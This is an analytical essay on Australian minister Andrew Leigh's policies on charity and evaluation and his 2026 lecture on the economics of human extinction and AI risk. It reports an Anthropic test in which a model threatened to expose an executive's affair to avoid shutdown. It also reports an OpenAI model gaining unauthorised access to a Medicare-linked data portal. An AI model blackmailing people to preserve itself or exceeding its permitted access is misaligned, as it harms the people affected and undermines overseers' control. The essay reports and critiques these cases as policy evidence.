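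The cost is real but not a very convincing explanation. At a 45% tax rate, the government would give up $70 million in revenue on about $156 million of donations, and its own target was to raise giving by many billions. Clare Ozich, who runs a campaign for the reform at the legal charity Justice Connect, told the Melbourne event that for this reason she didn't "really buy the cost argument". The government had also turned down one of the Commission's proposed savings. Asked at the Press Club whether it was fair for wealthy families to get a deduction for giving to wealthy private schools, Leigh called it appropriate so long as the gift wasn't tied to the benefits of a particular child. Schools have the support of many more voters than nuclear disarmament does, and that probably explains the government's decisions better than cost does.

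In September 2026 Parliament passed a law that expanded deductible status and reformed giving funds. The announcement, *Legislation to strengthen the tax system passes the Parliament* (Leigh, Chalmers and Mulino, 2026), doesn't identify the charities that gained the status. The expansion is probably much narrower than the one the Commission proposed, given what Leigh had said about cost three months earlier.

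### Twice as much giving

Leigh said in June 2026 that the government was on track to double philanthropy by 2030. Australians gave charities $13.4 billion in 2021, and the Productivity Commission calculated that if giving kept growing at 7.9% a year, it would reach about $26.5 billion in 2029–30, almost double the 2021 figure without any new policy. After inflation, the Commission expected a rise of only 48%, so doubling would be well above the existing trend only if measured in real terms. At the Melbourne event, Ryan Ginard of the Minderoo Foundation said that giving had recently risen by $5 billion only because Minderoo's founders, Andrew and Nicola Forrest, gave that amount, and that it would otherwise have fallen.

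An effective altruist would instead object that the target measures how much people give but not how much good their donations do. If the best charities do ten times as much good per dollar as the average one, moving one dollar in nine from average charities to the best would do as much good as doubling all giving, without anyone giving more. Effective Altruism Australia thinks the gap is often larger than tenfold.

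Leigh seems to know that the amount people give isn't all that matters. In the Institute of Community Directors Australia's *How can the board plan for succession when we barely have time*, a speaker who appears to be Leigh worries that donors without good measures of impact will judge charities by their administrative costs, and so push down wages in an already underpaid sector. Effective altruists have made the same point about overheads for years. But the target does nothing to encourage donors to make better choices.

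His target also fits awkwardly with his hopes for civic life, because a few billionaires could meet it while everyone else became less involved. The Commission found that fewer taxpayers were claiming donations, while those who did were giving more, and that the top 1% of earners made almost half of all deductible gifts. Leigh told the Press Club that the share of Australians doing formal volunteering had fallen from 30% in 2019 to 23% in 2025. He favours community foundations, which raise money to spend on local needs, as one remedy. Ginard credited a new tax category with bringing in about 80 of them, and Leigh promised that ministers would no longer have a veto over their status. These foundations may do a lot for Australian towns, but Leigh's support for them owes little to effective altruism.

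### Influence and resemblance

The Australian Centre for Evaluation is the policy that looks most like effective altruism. The government set it up inside the Treasury in 2023 to test government programmes rigorously, with randomised trials where possible. According to the National Press Club summary of his speech that year, Leigh compared this to the way doctors test new treatments, and warned that simple before-and-after comparisons often make a useless programme look successful. For instance, some unemployed people who find work after a training course would have found it anyway.

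Randomised trials used to be expensive because researchers had to track people down and survey them. In *Evaluating Policy Impact*, Leigh (2023) argues that governments can now run them more cheaply with administrative data, the records they already hold, such as those on tax and welfare payments. In reply to the usual ethical objection, he argues that it might be wrong to withhold a programme that certainly works, but that if nobody knows whether it works, it might be wrong not to test it. He was still promoting trials in the northern autumn of his fifth year in office, when he lectured on them in Perth and spoke at a showcase of the centre's work.

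Effective altruists can't take much credit for the centre. Leigh was arguing for randomised trials years before his first known contact with the movement. He and the movement both took the method from medicine and development economics, but they use it for different purposes. The centre can show whether a job scheme gets people into jobs, but it has no mandate to ask whether the money would do more good if spent on malaria nets in Malawi, which is the question effective altruism starts with.

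The same caution applies to a speech Leigh gave to Canberra economists in November 2023, which offered ten lessons for people who want to maximise their impact. He advised them to use the best evidence, consider expected value and "think in magnitudes, not just in signs", meaning to consider the size of an effect as well as its direction. This advice is standard economics, though it would also fit in an effective altruist careers guide. The movement's influence is easier to see in his choice of subjects, above all extinction, than in his methods or his government's charity laws.

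### Other legislators

Few elected politicians have engaged with these ideas at such length. The closest parallel in Britain is probably Martin Rees, an astronomer who published a book on threats to civilisation in 2003, has sat in the House of Lords since 2005, and co-founded the Cambridge centre that co-hosted Leigh's 2022 talk. Rees can speak about the science with more authority, but unlike Leigh he has never had to win an election or serve as a minister. Leigh is also an economist, and is interested in how much prevention should cost.

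Leigh compares less well with Scott Wiener, who as a California state senator wrote a 2025 law that requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. Wiener has written far less than Leigh about why extinction matters, but he has changed the law on AI, one of its possible causes. Part of the difference is opportunity, since Leigh has no portfolio for AI or national security. He is responsible for charities, so the part of the problem closest to his work is the tax treatment of groups that work on catastrophic risk.

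## The 2026 lecture on the economics of human extinction

On 21 May 2026, Leigh gave the annual Giblin Lecture at the University of Tasmania. It honours Lyndhurst Giblin, who, like Leigh, was a Labor member of parliament and a professor of economics. In the University of Tasmania's *The Economics of Human Extinction* (2026), the organisers said the lecture would explain why societies respond slowly to catastrophic threats. Leigh had put much of the blame on populists in his 2021 book, but the lecture text, in the Australian Treasury's *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026), doesn't mention populism. Leigh now argues that ordinary incentives lead even sensible governments and firms to spend too little on survival.

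Ord, Singer and Wiblin, whom Leigh had interviewed in 2019, commented on drafts. So did Gans, who had doubted in his review of the 2021 book that such dangers would kill everyone, and Andrew Charlton, a fellow assistant minister. Leigh doesn't say in his acknowledgements what changed because of their comments.

Economists usually study disasters that allow recovery, such as recessions and wars. Leigh shows how extinction differs by adding a survival term to a standard formula for social welfare:

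W = E ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) · u(c_t) · S_t dt

Here c_t is consumption at time t, and u(c_t) is the wellbeing, or utility, that people get from it. The factor e^(−ρt) discounts later wellbeing at rate ρ. S_t equals 1 while humanity survives and 0 after extinction. The integral adds up discounted wellbeing over all future time, and E takes the expected value because nobody knows when S_t will fall. A depression lowers c_t until the economy recovers, whereas extinction sets S_t to 0 permanently and so removes all later wellbeing from the sum.

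That amount depends heavily on ρ. If wellbeing stays constant, everything more than a century away makes up less than 1% of the total when ρ is 5%, but about 90% when ρ is 0.1%. Leigh repeats his 2021 objection to discounting lives but never gives ρ a value.

### Counting only people now alive

The first half of Leigh's case relies on the value of a statistical life and does not depend on longtermism. Economists derive this figure from what people pay to reduce small risks of death. If people will pay $10,000 each to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying, the value of a statistical life is $10 million.

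American agencies use roughly that figure when they set safety rules. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) applies it to AI and supposes a 1% chance that AI kills everyone. Removing that risk is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, to each person, which is more than American GDP per person of about $85,000 a year. Spread over 20 years, it comes to $5,000 a year each, or about 6% of GDP.

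That sum assumes that money can remove the whole risk. In Jones's baseline case, money can remove at most half of it, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter. Even so, he finds that the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. If he halves the value of a life to $5 million, the best amount falls to 8.3%.

Leigh reports that Jones's "baseline selfish calibration" justifies spending above 8% of GDP to reduce the risk from AI. The number is right, but it is the mean (8.1%) of ten million simulations that Jones ran with different assumptions, all placing no value on future generations. The best amount to spend was at least 1% of GDP in about 65% of the runs, and zero in 33% because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. With Jones's other baseline assumptions unchanged, a 0.1% risk from AI would justify no spending.

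The least certain part of Jones's calculation is how much spending on AI safety would reduce the chance of extinction. Economists have often studied what people pay for safety, but nobody has measured this effect, so Jones tries values from no effect to almost complete success. Someone who thinks such work is mostly futile could accept all his other numbers and still favor spending nothing.

Leigh also borrows Jones's comparison with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of the population. He argues that if this made sense, significant spending on existential risk shouldn't seem fanciful. Jones is more careful here and warns that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. The comparison shows how much people will give up in an emergency, but not how much they should spend.

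### Counting people not yet born

When Jones gives weight to just one future generation, as large as the present one, his baseline estimate rises from 15.8% of GDP to 29.5%.

Leigh discusses whether to count future people using the British philosopher Derek Parfit's distinction between the total view and person-affecting views. On a person-affecting view, extinction is terrible only for the people it kills. On the total view, the loss of all the good lives that would have followed also matters. Leigh defines the person-affecting view more narrowly than usual, saying that an outcome is better only if it is better for "a living person". Many philosophers with person-affecting views also care about people who will be born whatever happens.

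In 2021 Leigh more or less assumed the total view. He now concedes that it has difficulties, though he doesn't describe them. The best known is what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. A world of ten billion people with a wellbeing of 100 each has a total wellbeing of one trillion. A world of two trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, with a wellbeing of 1 each, has a total of two trillion. On the total view, the second world is better, which most people find very hard to accept.

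Leigh settles for the weaker claim that additional good lives must have some moral value. He points out that parents dream about their great-great-grandchildren and that artists imagine others building on their ideas. These are good reasons to want humanity to continue, but they give little support to the total view, because the parents and artists exist now and a person-affecting view can count what they would lose.

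He also cites an estimate that future people could outnumber everyone who has lived so far by a billion billion to one. On the full total view, reducing the risk of extinction by one part in a billion billion would be worth as much as all 100 billion lives so far. Leigh never does this multiplication, which would have ranked any policy with even the slightest connection to survival above everything else a government does.

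Leigh draws on Ord and MacAskill to describe what extinction would destroy. Ord treats the value of the future as the area under a curve. An ordinary disaster dents the curve, while extinction removes all the area that would have followed. Leigh expresses Ord's idea of humanity's potential in economic terms as the option value of survival, the value of keeping possibilities open. MacAskill adds that later generations will probably have wiser values, so survival also protects moral progress. This depends on values improving, and a long future under the surveillance regimes that Leigh feared in 2021 would be worth much less.

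Even people who count all future generations equally need not prioritize preventing extinction. Alexandrie and Eden's *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective?* shows that, in standard population models, other policies can also have lasting benefits large enough to make them at least as cost-effective as reducing extinction risk. This result doesn't undermine Leigh's main claim that societies spend too little on survival, but it does count against his closing suggestion that protecting humanity's future may be the most important economic task.

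Leigh further complicates the calculation by including wild animals. Vertebrates capable of feeling may outnumber humans by between 1,000 and 100,000 to one, and he cites the philosopher Gary O'Brien's argument that most of them may suffer more than they enjoy life. If so, human survival might matter mainly because people could one day reduce that suffering. Leigh doesn't discuss the possibility that people could also increase animal suffering, for example by farming more animals.

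Leigh's last qualification concerns Knightian uncertainty, in which nobody can put a reliable probability on an outcome, so expected value is hard to calculate. He still uses cost-benefit analysis because he sees no other disciplined way to weigh so large a loss. That is reasonable for the first half of his case, where Jones can test a range of risks and report the results, but it works less well once the future population is also a guess.

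### Why societies spend too little

Leigh starts from the gap between what preventing extinction is worth to everyone and what it is worth to whoever pays for it. Future people have the most to lose from extinction, but they can't vote, sue or buy insurance. Governments can leave the cost to others, because a safer laboratory in one country protects all the rest. Firms profit from making a technology more capable, while much of the benefit of making it safer goes to rivals and strangers. Insurers can price house fires, which affect about one home in 300 each year, but nobody has a comparable record for extinction. Voters can also see a government respond to a crisis, but not the catastrophes it prevents.

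Free-riding between countries probably explains the most, and it doesn't require anyone to care about future generations. Jones imagines a single decision-maker who pays all the costs and gets all the benefits. Australia has about a third of 1% of the world's people, so foreigners would get nearly all the benefit of any risk reduction it paid for. Jones's percentages therefore can't serve as a target for one country's budget.

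Leigh's argument about uncertainty is weaker. He worries that official estimates may be lower than the true risk, but with so little evidence they could just as easily be higher. His point that extinction leaves no chance to learn and try again is more convincing, since a country can recover from spending too much on prevention.

He puts the problem in a small model, p = p(A, D), where p is the probability of extinction, A is the stock of dangerous capability and D is defensive capacity. More A raises the risk and more D lowers it, so prevention can work either by slowing A or by building D. (In the version that the Australian Treasury published, one sign implies that prevention weakens defence, which must be a slip.)

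Leigh doesn't say how A and D combine, so his model can't be used to calculate the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk is p = A/(A + D). If A is 1 and D is 9, the risk is 10%. If both double, it stays at 10%, but if A triples while D doubles, it rises to about 14%. In this example, growth doesn't raise the risk as long as defence keeps up, and Leigh accordingly cares more about the "composition of innovation" than about its speed.

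### Dangerous capability and AI

Two months earlier, in the Australian Treasury's *Ted Evans Lecture, Brisbane* (2026), Leigh had treated AI mainly as a challenge to economic theory. For instance, an essay no longer reveals much about a student's ability if the student can get it from a chatbot. In Tasmania, he said AI was probably the most dangerous technology humanity has created.

In his model, A includes more powerful AI systems, greater autonomy, better hacking and faster AI-assisted research. D includes testing, monitoring, institutions willing to slow a release, and alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people want. He thinks competition makes A grow much faster than D.

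Leigh had better evidence in this lecture than in 2021, when he relied on a program that paused Tetris. He described a simulation by the AI company Anthropic in which a model, acting as a company's email agent, discovered that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. Most other leading models usually did the same. Researchers had built the scenario to test for this kind of behaviour, so the result shows that models are capable of blackmail, but not how often they would resort to it in a real office.

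Leigh cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers on the size of the risk. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. In the Australian Treasury's *Interview with Ryk Goddard, Hobart Breakfast, ABC Radio* (2026), recorded on the day of the lecture, he shortened this to a 5% chance that superintelligence "ends the world", and said he wouldn't board a plane with those odds. He made the same mistake as with Ord's one in six, because the survey's estimate includes a loss of power that people could survive. He also fears that a company or government that controls a superintelligent system could become too powerful for rivals, voters or treaties to check.

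Leigh suggests limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. He also likes a proposal for "wise AI", which would recognise its uncertainty and consider different people's perspectives. But an AI that understands those perspectives might also be better at manipulating people, so "wise AI" could add to A as well as D. Leigh accepts that the same tools can help attackers and defenders, and gives the clearer example of biological modelling, which can improve the design of both vaccines and pathogens.

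Leigh's other main case is biology. Researchers have counted 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019, which killed nine people. Leigh concludes that terrorists kept trying and lacked only the ability, which AI might now give them. But the record could also mean that very few groups want to start a plague.

### Five priorities and a small institute

Leigh ends the lecture with five priorities. He says governments should consider how new technologies affect the risk of extinction as well as jobs and growth. They should also take prevention more seriously, govern frontier technologies with more foresight and work with other countries. Economists should study survival as carefully as equity and efficiency. He proposes no funding, legislation or deadlines for these priorities.

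Australia's AI Safety Institute had the nearest thing to a budget for these ideas. It was to receive $29.8 million over four years and then $7.9 million a year, according to the Australian Parliament's *Table Request from Canavan to Secretary DISR*. By comparison, one per cent of Australian GDP would be more than $25 billion a year. Shepparton News puts the budget of the institute's British counterpart at $120 million a year. The Australian institute is part of the industry department and gives advice but doesn't regulate, according to AAP's *AI on a budget*. The philosopher Kate Conroy, who runs it, plans to work on both immediate harms and frontier risks, according to the ADM+S Centre's *Red warning light*.

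Three weeks before the lecture, another member of parliament, Chaney (2026), had used *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* to ask for $100 million a year. Leigh suggested only that Australia should excel in a narrow field, such as biosecurity or the evaluation of AI models. A backbencher can ask for money more freely than an assistant minister, and AI wasn't in Leigh's portfolio. It was closer to that of Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, who in *AI Safety Forum* thanked the organisers of a Sydney conference for their work on AI safety.

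Leigh's record on regulation is harder to reconcile with the lecture. He told ABC listeners that you have to think about how to build the guardrails before the highway. But the government had dropped its plan for mandatory AI guardrails and decided to rely on existing laws. De Silva reports in *Fears rogue AI could lead to ultimate demise of humans* that Leigh was among the senior Labor figures who had argued for light-touch regulation.

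The government changed its mind after an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access in June 2026 to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced on 10 November that frontier AI companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls and quickly report incidents. A new regulator would be able to impose large penalties. White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, describes the plan as the government's response to the Medicare incident. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) notes that the government had set no date for the legislation.

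These measures would add to what Leigh calls defensive capacity, but there is no sign that his lecture prompted them. The sequence fits his point about politics, since warnings about AI had not been enough to save the earlier guardrails, but a visible failure brought them back within months.

### Gas projects and infinite costs

ABC presenter Ryk Goddard asked Leigh whether it was contradictory to talk about existential threats while his government was approving so many gas projects. Leigh defended the government's record on renewable energy, then said that his subject was "species-ending outcomes" rather than merely bad ones. The distinction is fair, since gas projects are very unlikely to end the species, but it also let him move away from an awkward question about the government's approvals.

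The Canberra columnist Crispin Hull took up the same complaint in July and added a more basic one. Cost-benefit analysis multiplies the chance of a loss by its size, so a 5% chance of losing $100,000 to burglars makes prevention worth up to $5,000. In *Weakness of economics of extinction*, Hull argues that this fails for extinction because the cost is infinite, which makes the price worth paying to avoid it infinite too, and no government would accept that. He also attributes to Leigh the view that traditional economics can't deal with the problem.

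Leigh wants to keep cost-benefit analysis, and Jones's paper shows how. At $10 million each, 8 billion lives are worth $80 quadrillion, which is enormous but finite, and a 1% risk of losing them is worth a hundredth as much. Hull's objection is stronger against the second half of Leigh's argument. If future lives are not discounted and humanity has some chance of lasting forever, the total in Leigh's welfare formula can be infinite. Any reduction in the chance of extinction could then be worth any price. Leigh avoids this result only because he does not put numbers on that half of his argument.

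Hull concludes that "morality and economics do not mix", because people who burn fossil fuels pass the harm to future generations. Economists' standard answer is to tax the harm, and Leigh's lecture is largely about harms of this kind. But that answer is only useful if governments act on it, and Hull was right that Australia could do more about its own fossil fuels than about a superintelligence built overseas.

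### "What Should AI Love?"

On 7 October 2026, Leigh shared a stage at the National Press Club with Father Paolo Benanti, at an event organised with the Italian embassy. In his opening remarks, *What Should AI Love?*, Leigh (2026) mentioned extinction in one sentence, saying that some of the people building the most advanced models now believe that, at the extreme, rogue superintelligence could end humanity. He added that the AI Safety Institute was working on the dangers of AI. The remarks were short, which left little room for equations, but he also chose a different subject.

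Leigh was mainly worried about AI taking the place of other people. He cited a study in which 105 cancer patients compared sympathetic messages from doctors and an AI, without knowing which were which, and preferred the AI's 72% of the time. In a randomised experiment, 15 minutes with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as 15 minutes with a person. The researchers measured this immediately afterwards, and Leigh suspected that the comfort might not last. The only support he offered was that he is "a Gen Xer", but he was right that the experiment couldn't show whether the comfort would last.

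After asking in May how society could protect its future wellbeing, Leigh turned in October to what values AI systems should have. He took his answer from Pope Leo's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*. Leo draws on Saint Augustine to argue that what societies love ultimately shapes them, and he calls for a "civilization of love". Leigh admitted that this language makes policymakers uncomfortable but thought it drew attention to the relationships that AI encourages. He wanted systems that help people connect with one another and think for themselves.

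The two approaches are compatible, and the encyclical may reach listeners who would never read a welfare formula. But love is a poor guide to how much a government should spend on preventing an engineered plague, and Leigh didn't use it for that. He recommended supporting neighbourhood groups, sporting clubs, community foundations and local charities, much as he had when he wrote about social capital in 2020.
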